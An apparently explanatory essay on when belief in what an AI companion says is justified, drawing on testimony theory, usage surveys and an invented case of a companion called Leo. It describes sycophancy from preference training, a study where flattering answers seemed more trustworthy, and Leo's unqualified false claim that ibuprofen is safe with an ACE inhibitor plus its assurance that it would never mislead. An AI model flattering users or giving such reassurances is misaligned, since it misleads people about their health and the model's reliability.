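# When Is It Justified to Believe What an AI Companion Says?

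## What are testimony and an AI companion?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that its maker presents, or its user treats, as a friend or partner. Some companions run in dedicated apps, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that some users talk to much as they would to a friend. Users form beliefs from these conversations, such as that a rash is harmless or that a brother meant no offence. Whether it is reasonable to hold beliefs formed this way is a new case of an old problem, which philosophers call the epistemology of testimony. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and testimony is the philosophers' word for what one person tells another. David Hume and Thomas Reid took opposite sides on the problem for human speakers in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about it.

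### Testimony and justification

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any everyday telling, not only for statements in court, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains. A neighbour who mentions that the pharmacy shuts at six has testified. More exactly, testimony is telling someone that something is so, offered as a ground for believing it. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage is not testifying, because the shout isn't offered as a ground for believing there is a fire.

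Testimonial justification is what makes it reasonable to believe something because one was told it. A belief can be justified in this way and still be false. If a neighbour who has always been right about local shops says when the pharmacy closes, it is reasonable to believe her, even if the pharmacy changed its hours this morning and now shuts at five. A belief can also be true without being justified, as when someone takes the word of a known fantasist who happens to be right.

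Knowledge is also distinct from justified belief. If a colleague has lost the invitation to a meeting, she might guess that it starts at three and say so as confidently as if she had just checked. If it does start at three, her listener has a true belief and had good reason to form it, but most philosophers would deny that he knows when the meeting starts, because she was guessing. A few philosophers also hold that someone can know something without being justified in believing it. Robert Audi, for example, sets demanding conditions for a hearer's belief to be justified, but is more lenient about knowledge because he does not think it requires justification. For a companion's user, finding out whether the companion got something right does not settle whether she was right to believe it.

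A defeater is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Suppose someone hears from a friend that a café is open, walks there, and finds the lights off and the chairs on the tables. The friend is as honest as before, but it is no longer reasonable to believe her about the café. Some defeaters concern the claim itself, as the lights and chairs do. Others concern the speaker, such as learning that the friend has not been to that street for a year. Further evidence can also remove a defeater. If the owner comes to the door and explains that a fuse has blown, the original belief is justified again.

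A defeater is of little use to a hearer who would never notice it, so many philosophers also require hearers to monitor speakers. A hearer monitors a speaker if she would notice and respond to signs that the speaker is insincere or mistaken. For example, a person buying a used car monitors the seller if she keeps some attention on whether he hesitates, and would ask again about the rust if he did. Even if the seller is honest and gives no warning signs, she is still monitoring, because she would have noticed them. A buyer who daydreams through the same sales talk is not monitoring, even if he hears the same words and forms the same true beliefs.

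Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer needs beyond this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with two cases. In one, a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. In the other, you hear the same news from a stranger you know nothing about. You are clearly justified in believing the friend, but it is much less clear that you are justified in believing the stranger. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her unless she has reason to doubt it. Both agree that an unanswered reason for doubt, called a defeater, destroys justification. They disagree about what a hearer needs when she has no defeater, as is usually the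 case for someone chatting with an AI companion.

### Relying and trusting

People rely on a shelf to hold their books and on a thermometer to show whether a child has a fever. If the shelf falls, its owner may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. Trusting a person leaves room for betrayal because it involves counting on that person's goodwill or sense of commitment, as well as on regular behaviour. But one can also rely on a person without trusting him, as a burglar relies on a householder's regular bedtime.

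Both attitudes can lead to belief, but they are reasonable under different conditions. Someone can reasonably rely on the thermometer only if it is accurate and she has some grounds for thinking so. She can reasonably trust a friend's word only if the friend is competent and honest towards her. An AI companion blurs this distinction because it is a manufactured product, like the thermometer, but its way of talking invites people to trust it as they would a friend.

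### How makers build companions, and how companions earn money

An AI companion is built on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. The model becomes a companion mostly through what the developers and the user add around it.

The most visible addition is a persona. A developer writes a description of a character, with a name, a manner of speaking and often a backstory, and the software puts it before the conversation so that the model replies in character. Many apps let the user write or adjust the character. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report on American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and media, notes that companion platforms may present their characters as virtual friends, confidants and even therapists. According to the Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship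 I*, companions also imitate self-disclosure, the sharing of private thoughts and feelings, which encourages users to share more of their own.

The second addition is memory. A language model does not retain past chats by itself. The software around it stores past messages, or short summaries of them, searches the store when the user writes something new, and gives the model whatever looks relevant along with the new message. When this works, the companion can bring up the user's job interview from last month without being asked. It can also fail in ways the user cannot see. A summary may have dropped or garbled a detail, and if the search finds nothing, the model can still produce a fluent "recollection" of something that never happened.

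AI companions, like general assistants, are also trained on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the one they like better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to build a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. People tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, but they also like agreement. This is one source of sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

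Companion firms charge subscriptions, sell extras inside the app or carry advertising, and all of these bring in more money when users keep coming back. The Star's newspaper report *Lonely?* (2026) says that technology companies see a lucrative opportunity in AI companions, and that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested them as an answer to American loneliness. This commercial motive does not make a companion's statements false. The firm has some reason to care about accuracy, since a user who catches a serious mistake may cancel. But that reason is weakest when the user cannot catch the mistake, and a firm that depends on return visits gains little from advice that sends her elsewhere.

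General assistants lack most of the romance and backstory of companion apps, but users can still treat them as friends. Researchers at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 44% use ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer use Character.ai. Even if only a small share of ChatGPT's users treat it as a friend, they could easily outnumber the users of the specialised apps.

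### How many people use them

Gallup ran the largest recent survey of young people with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, from 28 May to 21 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Almost half of the Australians who had used AI as a companion rated the companionship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common.

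Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though the researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to companions, companions affect loneliness, or something else explains both. Around 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all belonged to the 33% who used companions, at least 26% of the sample would have both a companion and a strong in-person friendship. Most of these young companion users therefore have someone else they could ask.

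Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Among the children who used AI of any kind, 57% had asked it about their health or body. Another question found that 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of these sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. With a question about their health or body, 12% of all the children and 27% of daily AI users said they would turn to a chatbot before an adult.

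Only 51% of the same children had heard from a school or teacher how to tell whether information from AI is accurate. Only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, and the researchers counted rejecting it as the right answer. That scoring is crude, since current models sort true statements from false ones far better than chance. Still, a child who thinks that the program has checked what it tells her is mistaken about where the answer came from.

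Figures for adults vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon's broader question helps explain its higher figure of 27%. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that Elon's list of social uses begins with amusing or entertaining oneself, so a person who asks ChatGPT for a comic poem can count as a companion user. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) used a still broader measure and found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, including those who tried one once. Autonomy also put the users of English-language companion apps at more than 16 million a day and 68 million a month worldwide.

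A person can believe what a chatbot says about a private matter without calling it a friend, so counting only people who use chatbots for "companionship" is probably the wrong measure for questions about belief. Nearly half of the people aged 11 to 25 in an Ipsos survey of France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). In Pew's survey, 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, five times as many as use them for companionship.

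### Ana and Leo

An invented case makes the problem easier to handle. Ana has talked every night for six months with a companion called Leo. In the course of one week Leo tells her four things:

- (a) that ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure tablets, which are an ACE inhibitor;
- (b) that she said in March that her sister had apologised;
- (c) that she was right to leave her job;
- (d) that it cares about her and would never mislead her.

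Ana herself would use the word "tells", but it is disputed whether a program can tell anyone anything in the sense that the definition of testimony requires.

The first claim is false as it stands. Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a common class of drug that lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels. In *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, the NHS asks patients to tell their doctor if they are taking ibuprofen. In *Cautions with other medicines*, its advice on ibuprofen, it says that anyone on medicine for high blood pressure should tell a doctor before starting it. The danger is mainly to the kidneys. Ibuprofen blocks prostaglandins, natural chemicals that help keep the kidneys' blood vessels open, and as Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* explains, the two drugs together can reduce blood flow to the kidneys too much. Ibuprofen also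 makes the body hold on to salt and water, which works against ramipril.

The danger depends on the patient. The American label for lisinopril, another ACE inhibitor, reproduced on DrugCentral, carries a warning that the combination may damage kidney function in people who are elderly, are short of fluid (as people on diuretics, or water tablets, may be) or already have weak kidneys. The damage may include acute kidney failure, but it is usually reversible. A doctor who knew Ana's age, kidney function and other medicines might allow her a low dose for a few days. Leo's unqualified "safe" leaves all of this out, and Ana couldn't tell from the sentence that anything was missing.

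Ana could check (a) in a minute with a pharmacist. To check (b), she would need to find the March conversation, if the app still keeps it. That would show only what she typed, not whether her sister really apologised, and Ana is Leo's only source on that. Claim (c) is a judgement about her life, also based entirely on what she told Leo, probably on evenings when she was angry with her employer. Claim (d) is about Leo itself. If true, it would seem to give the other three only limited support, because a speaker who would never mislead anyone can still be mistaken, for example about ibuprofen.

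## Does a companion testify, or is it more like an instrument?

Ana would say that Leo told her ibuprofen was safe. Many philosophers of testimony would deny this, because they think only persons can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to the assumptions that testifiers must intend to testify, be answerable to norms, and be the kind of thing one can trust. On the usual view, machines meet none of these conditions.

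### The case against machine testimony

Most definitions treat testimony as something a speaker does on purpose. Jennifer Lackey's is looser, but her view still excludes Leo. On her definition, a speaker testifies if she reasonably intends to convey some information, or if a hearer can reasonably take her act of communication as conveying it. Ana takes Leo's message about ibuprofen that way, but Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have desires and motives. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but adds that a passenger who discovers that a machine made the announcement still has her basis for believing it.

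Answerability is the second requirement. If a neighbour gives people false directions, they can fault her for carelessness or dishonesty. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. Karen Jones, building on Annette Baier's account of betrayal, concluded that nobody can trust machinery in the full sense.

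Freiman agrees that machines lack all three features, but he thinks philosophers can still study what people learn from them. He challenges the first requirement by pointing out that readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life from diaries published after her death, though she did not write them to inform those readers. He applies the other two requirements to the people behind the machine. Someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who built and maintain it, and responsibility for an AI's output likewise lies with the people who made it. So many people contribute that it may be hard to say who is to blame for a particular error, and Freiman leaves that problem for later work.

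These replies fit Leo less well than they fit a diary or a bridge. Plath meant what she wrote, even if she meant it for herself, and the engineers checked that their bridge would hold. Nobody at Leo's maker considered the sentence about ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors. At most, the firm can take responsibility for how often its system is right about medicines. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

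### New categories for machine output

Freiman does not conclude that Leo testifies. He first proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but arrive in ordinary sentences. His later concept of AI-testimony is more exact. A person gains knowledge from a conversational AI by AI-testimony if:

- the output states something, or lets her infer it;
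- an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
- she experiences it much as she would experience the same statement from a person;
- what it states is true.

A defibrillator that plays a spoken instruction to attach the pads fails the second condition, because someone recorded the words in advance. A phone that reads out a brother's text message also fails it, because the brother is testifying, not the phone. The third condition can be met to different degrees, and a companion with a name, a voice and a memory of past conversations meets it more fully than most software.

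As a definition of knowledge, this is too generous because it doesn't require reliability. If Leo made a random claim about a drug and it happened to be true, Ana would meet all four conditions. But she would have no more knowledge than someone who believes a colleague's lucky guess about when a meeting starts.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, proposed a halfway position called quasi-testimony, on which devices can assert or testify under some conditions, even though they differ from people in four relevant ways. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony and considers the halfway category unnecessary. Christopher Green had reached a similar position by looking at the hearer. If she is in the same state of mind, takes in the same content and uses the same abilities as she would with a human speaker, Green sees no reason to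 withhold the word "testimony".

### Leo as an instrument

The older alternative is to treat Leo as an instrument, like a clock or thermometer. Goldberg calls a belief instrument-based when someone forms it by relying on an instrument's output. Ernest Sosa sets two conditions for such a belief to be justified. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having repeatedly seen it give good results or having heard from other people that it works.

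Freiman and Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so on Sosa's account nobody could learn the time from a clock. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, answers that people who look at a clock showing 1:55:06 come to believe only that it is about five to two. They interpret the reading, and they need the clock to be stable, meaning that its output varies with the facts in a constant way. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is a good source for anyone who knows this, while one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless.

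A second objection is that Leo produces sentences and a thermometer does not. Iizuka answers by classifying beliefs according to how the hearer treats the source. A hearer who takes a statement at face value treats the source as a testifier. If she uses the statement as a sign of something else, she treats the source as an instrument, even if it is a person. Iizuka's example is the story that Joseph Kennedy sold his shares before the 1929 crash because a shoeshine boy had recommended buying. Treating people this way can be disrespectful, but few would mind it with a chatbot, and users can rephrase a question many times and share the quirks they find. Ana could do the same with Leo's verdict on her job. At face value, the verdict means that she was right to leave, but as an instrument reading it may show only how she described her employer.

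For statements taken at face value, Iizuka offers a small model of how a careful user can do better than her source. Let *a* be the share of the AI's statements that are true, and let *b* be the user's chance of judging a statement correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a statement she believes is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

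If an AI is right 60% of the time and a user judges its statements correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements she believes are true. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, that figure falls to 60%, the AI's own accuracy. Ana knows no pharmacology, so her judgement of (a) is probably close to a coin toss. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knows whether an AI's false statements carry signs that people can detect, and that people who unconsciously treat it as human may look for the wrong signs.

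### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a more radical claim, that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning. Leading theories of meaning suggest this for different reasons. Some hold that words refer to things only through the right causal or social links. Others require a speaker who has intentions, or one who follows conventions and could have done otherwise. Yet people do get information from chatbots. Mallory proposes that they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character and its text is a prop, like a carpet that children pretend is lava.

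The test case is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He attributed such reactions to delusion. Mallory instead compares her to a theatregoer who weeps for a character. If she had really believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

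People can learn about the world from a game like this. Someone who says that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot is using a pretence to give its real location. Mallory calls this prop-oriented make-believe, and contrasts it with play for the sake of the story. A pocket calculator works the same way. Users treat the marks on its screen as answers, and this is reasonable because the marks reliably match the correct sums.

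Companions make the distinction hard to apply. In a single evening Ana may enjoy Leo's invented childhood as a story and then ask about her tablets, and Leo answers both in the same voice. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. "Ibuprofen is safe with your tablets" may suit the character of a reassuring friend, but Ana still has to decide outside the game whether to take ibuprofen. Mallory also grants that some users are deluded. A user who sincerely believes claim (d), that Leo cares about her, is no longer pretending.

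Other philosophers reject this starting point. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the ordinary assumption that chatbot sentences mean what they seem to mean, without assuming that the chatbot performs any speech act in producing them. This seems a better starting point, because a sentence can have meaning even if nobody has asserted it, as the sentences in a phrasebook do. If Leo's sentences have meaning in this way, the harder problem is whether Leo can assert anything.

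### Can language models assert?

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot. Almotahari uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word, and takes successful cases as the guide to what it is. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
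2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models cannot assert.

Step 2 is likely to be the most disputed. Almotahari defends it by appealing to fairness: in a joint activity, someone who receives discursive respect owes it in return. If Ana walked off while a friend was mid-sentence, she would owe the friend an explanation or an apology, but she owes Leo nothing if she closes the app while Leo is still replying. So Leo cannot have been showing her discursive respect. Some users do feel they should be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari suggests that a pretence is spilling over into their feelings, as when gamers dislike hurting a virtual dog.

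The argument is weakest in assuming that respect always creates an obligation. Almotahari accepts that an adult can show discursive respect to a very young child who owes none in return, because the adult is a caretaker. So what one party owes depends on the standing of both, as well as on whether the other shows respect. A critic could say that a machine might be reliably disposed to serve its user's purposes and still be owed nothing, because nothing can hurt it. Almotahari would deny that this disposition is respect, since on this account obligating the other party is part of what respect is. Even if that is correct, it doesn't settle how good a source of truths the disposition is.

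Almotahari uses the same argument against Freiman and Miller, who asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. They thought listeners gain knowledge in the same way in both cases. Almotahari disagrees, because only the employee is cooperating with the passengers. The computer may be more like a reliable clock, or like an animal whose calls reliably signal danger. Passengers can still learn their departure time from it.

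Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that current models assert, but they use a different test. A system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has had only its first training on text fails the first requirement. One that developers have further trained for correctness may pass it, but still fails the second. People stop believing a neighbour who misleads them, and she has reason to mind. Ana can scold Leo and Leo will apologise, but it is hard to see what Leo loses. For Butlin and Viebahn, the obstacle is the system's place in a social practice, while for Almotahari it is the system's lack of a certain moral standing. The two views could therefore differ over a future system that people could sanction but could not hurt.

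Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertion, in which a person uses an AI to assert something on her behalf. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) reject proxy assertion as a general account of chatbot speech, along with fictionalism. They look at how assertion develops and propose a category of proto-assertion that includes chatbot speech.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that bears on part of this dispute. It tested whether language models take account of what assertion requires of a speaker, using a paradox that G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

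Researchers took 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay" (coherent), "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). They then asked 12 models whether a character called Robin made sense in saying the result. Every model except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on ranked the coherent sentence highest, Moore's sentence second and the contradiction last, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentence did not make it more acceptable. When Robin read the statement from a worksheet and then added the ending as her own comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the models were responding mainly to whether Robin was asserting the statement.

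The models did worse on the next test. Zheng and colleagues had each model rate what Robin would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she said it. A model that judged sentences by thinking about the speaker should give matching answers, but most did not. Depending on the model family, models with reasoning on accepted that Robin might have said Moore's sentence in 27% to 58% of the situations where they had earlier indicated she would not say it. Some models mentioned Moore in their written reasoning nearly every time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were not working out what a speaker must believe.

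This is only indirect evidence about Leo, because the models were judging Robin's assertions, and a system could do that perfectly without asserting anything itself, as a chess commentator can explain a game without playing in it. Eleven of the 12 models were open-weight, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. But the result does weaken one argument for AI assertion, because a model's good judgement about when people may assert things does not show that it bases that judgement on what assertion requires of a speaker.

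### What depends on the label

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new concepts such as AI-testimony help much. Even a good definition would not show when a person may rely on the output, and a bad one can hide interesting cases. Suppose a student hands in an essay she picked from several AI drafts. Her professor realizes that AI wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because the student chose the draft, Freiman's definition may exclude the case.

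Bell instead treats the AI as if it were a human testifier and checks which conclusions carry over. Following Mary Hesse's work on analogy in science, Bell accepts a conclusion if the human features it rests on have counterparts in the AI and no known difference undermines it. Advice on choosing between two experts carries over fairly well, since it depends on their track records and biases. Reasons for believing a friend that depend on her sincerity do not carry over, because Bell holds that AI lacks sincerity. The method can therefore help Ana assess Leo's claim about ibuprofen, but it can hardly help her assess its claim to care about her.

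Suppose a colleague had told Ana that ibuprofen was safe with her tablets. A non-reductionist would say she was justified in believing it unless she had some reason to doubt it. The same rule does not apply to a thermometer. People trust a new one from the pharmacy only because they have evidence that such devices usually work. So if Leo is an instrument, Ana needs grounds for thinking it is accurate, and having no reason to doubt it is not enough.

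Ana would have non-arbitrary grounds for relying on Leo's next answer about drug combinations if she had checked thirty earlier ones with a pharmacist and found them all correct. Six months of good film recommendations would not give her those grounds, just as a thermometer's accuracy on fevers is no evidence that it can measure the heat of an oven. On Sosa's account, Leo must also be reliable on questions like hers, so thirty correct answers would not justify her belief if Leo had got them right by luck. If the pharmacist had found that Leo tended to say "safe" without mentioning exceptions for certain patients, Ana could treat the word as Iizuka suggests, as a cue to ask about them.

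The label therefore matters most to non-reductionists and to anyone who holds the assurance view, on which a speaker gives a reason to believe by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. It matters much less to reductionists, who would ask for positive reasons even if Leo were a person. Treating Leo as an instrument may even make belief easier to justify in one respect. Sosa allows a user to learn from other people that an instrument is reliable, so a pharmacist's word that Leo is good on drug interactions could be enough. Reductionists do not let the reasons for believing a speaker rest on testimony in that way.

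## What evidence of reliability do reductionists demand, and can a user get it?

If someone asked Ana why she believes Leo about ibuprofen, she might answer that Leo has never let her down. Reductionists would want to know what that amounts to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their condition exactly. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if, and only if:

- she has positive reasons for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable, and these reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony;
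- she has no defeater that remains unanswered.

If Ana simply has no reason to doubt Leo, she meets only the second requirement.

### Global and local reductionism

David Hume gave the classic version of reductionism in 1748, holding that people are right to believe witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers have since distinguished two readings of this view. Global reductionists require reason to think that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer reasons that most of what people say is true, so the friend probably has one. Local reductionists require reason to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. For example, the friend may have announced new pets before, and the hearer may have visited and met them.

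Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends only the local version. She thinks the global project is hopeless, because children acquire their language and most of their picture of the world by trusting adults, and nobody can later set all of that aside and check it from scratch. She also thinks it is unnecessary, because a hearer can have excellent evidence about one speaker without knowing how truthful people are in general. And even if most assertions are true, a particular speaker may have an obvious motive to lie.

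Fricker's requirement is also less strict about testimony than the encyclopedia's formula. She requires that the evidence for a speaker's reliability not depend on that speaker's own word, but she allows it to depend on what the hearer has learned from other people. This matters when Ana checks Leo's answers with a pharmacist, because she is then taking the pharmacist's word. Under the encyclopedia's formula, the check is worthless if her reasons for trusting pharmacists rest on testimony, as they probably do. Fricker would count the check as long as Ana also has some grounds for thinking the pharmacist reliable.

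### Fricker's argument from gullibility

Fricker's target is the idea that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless something special counts against it. Her argument against it is roughly this:

1. Freak cases aside, an assertion is true only if the speaker is sincere and her belief is correct.
2. Every competent adult knows that people lie and make honest mistakes, and that on some subjects they do so often.
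3. If a significant share of the things in a group lack some feature, it is unreasonable to infer that one of them has it merely because it belongs to the group.
4. So it is unreasonable to believe an assertion merely because someone has made it.

Fricker's opponents argue that hearers have no independent way to check speakers, so if people learn anything from testimony, they must have a right to trust without checking. Fricker replies that hearers check all the time, by modest means. In her view, hearers should monitor a speaker throughout and may assume the speaker is sincere if they notice no sign of insincerity. They may also assume the speaker is competent, but only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name, where they work or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

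Drug interactions are clearly among the other subjects. Leo's claim that Ana mentioned her sister's apology in March looks more like a breakfast case, because a human friend who had heard the story would rarely make it up. But Fricker says these defaults hold only because people are nearly always right about such things, and would not hold in a community where people were not. The defaults depend on how well people remember, so Ana cannot apply them to Leo, whose memory works differently and can fail without any sign.

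### Objections to both versions

C. A. J. Coady raised two objections to global reductionism. The first is circularity. To confirm what Alice says, a hearer may have to rely on Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable, she may have to rely on Carly, and so on until the chain returns to Alice or continues forever. The second is that nobody has checked enough testimony at first hand. To know that testimony about history, medicine and biology is generally reliable, a person would have to verify a great many facts in each field herself. Both objections seem right, and Fricker accepts that the global project fails. She adds that the project groups together kinds of testimony with very different error rates, such as someone's descriptions of her taste in music and of her views on politics.

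The case of the stranger is an objection to local reductionism. A traveller in a new country asks the first person she sees for directions to her hotel, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing him, though she knows nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies that she can still draw on the context. For example, someone who did not know the way would probably have said so, and few people have anything to gain by misdirecting a tourist. Fricker can also accept that hearers sometimes lack the evidence they need, because she claims only that they can often get it.

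Small children are a harder case, since a three-year-old has no evidence that her parents are reliable but surely learns from them. Perrine notes in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that Fricker's later work seems to set a different standard for hearers who are still developing. That exception does not apply to Ana, who is an adult. A last objection, which Michaelian (2010) makes in *In defence of gullibility*, is that people may monitor too badly for monitoring to give them positive reasons.

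### How much one statement is worth

Other philosophers have answered the objections with probability theory, because it shows how a hearer can get a reason to believe from quite ordinary background knowledge. The tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. In its odds form, for a speaker who says that *p*, the rule is

P(*p* | says *p*) / P(not-*p* | says *p*) = [P(*p*) / P(not-*p*)] × [P(says *p* | *p*) / P(says *p* | not-*p*)].

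The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which reflect everything the hearer knew about *p* beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the speaker is to say *p* if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a traveller at a fork thinks the station is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so her prior probability for "left" is 0.5 and her prior odds are 1 to 1. From experience, she thinks a local would say "left" with probability 0.9 if the station is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. When a local says "left", her odds become 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82.

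If Ana had started with a prior of 0.1, perhaps because her map showed the station on the right, the same answer would have raised it to only 0.33. Fricker insists that a hearer keep her evidence about the speaker separate from her other evidence about the claim, so that she can weigh the two when they conflict. The odds form keeps them separate. A reductionist also needs to know how much more likely Leo is to say "safe" about a harmless combination than about a dangerous one. If he were equally likely to say it about both, the ratio would be 1 and his answer would give Ana no evidence.

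### What a track record buys

Someone can estimate a source's accuracy by checking its answers and counting how many are right. Suppose she starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she checks *n* answers and all are right, the expected accuracy is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is above 0.05 raised to the power 1 / (*n* + 1). After twenty right answers, the expected accuracy is 21/22, or about 95%, and there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is above about 87%.

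| Checked answers | Expected accuracy | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5, all right | 86% | 61% |
| 20, all right | 95% | 87% |
| 20, one wrong | 91% | 79% |
| 100, all right | 99% | 97% |
| 300, all right | 99.7% | 99% |

Twenty checks thus provide considerable evidence, more than enough for a film recommendation. They may not be enough for a question about a drug interaction, because an expected accuracy of 95% means about one wrong answer in 22. Fricker similarly says that people rightly check a speaker's credentials more carefully when a lot depends on the answer.

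The calculation assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the twenty, and that the source has not changed. The twenty must also include questions the source could have got wrong. If all twenty drug combinations were safe, a program that answered "safe" to everything would have a perfect record too. To learn how reliable Leo's "safe" is, Ana would have to include combinations she knows to be dangerous.

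Fricker regards a track record as second best. She thinks a hearer does better to understand why the speaker said what she said, and should rely on that understanding when it conflicts with the track record. She alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from its keeper every morning until the keeper kills it. If the chicken had understood the keeper's intentions, it would not have been surprised. Ana can understand a human friend in this way because she knows a lot about what makes people exaggerate or guess. She has much less idea why Leo produces one sentence and not another, so a track record is probably the best evidence she could collect for herself.

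### Can a companion's user build one?

A user can get this evidence for some questions. Ana could ask Leo about twenty drug combinations and look up the answers. But people never check most of the answers a companion gives them, and some can't be checked. Ana can't find out whether she was right to leave her job, because she will never see how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

Even when a user gets feedback, it can mislead her. If she takes ibuprofen with ramipril for three days and feels fine, she may count the answer as correct, though it left out the warning she needed and early kidney damage often has no symptoms. Her impression of the answers can mislead her too. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier 2026) describes a study whose participants could not tell flattering answers from balanced ones and rated the flattering ones as more trustworthy. If Ana judged Leo's reliability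 by impression, she might partly be measuring how often Leo had agreed with her.

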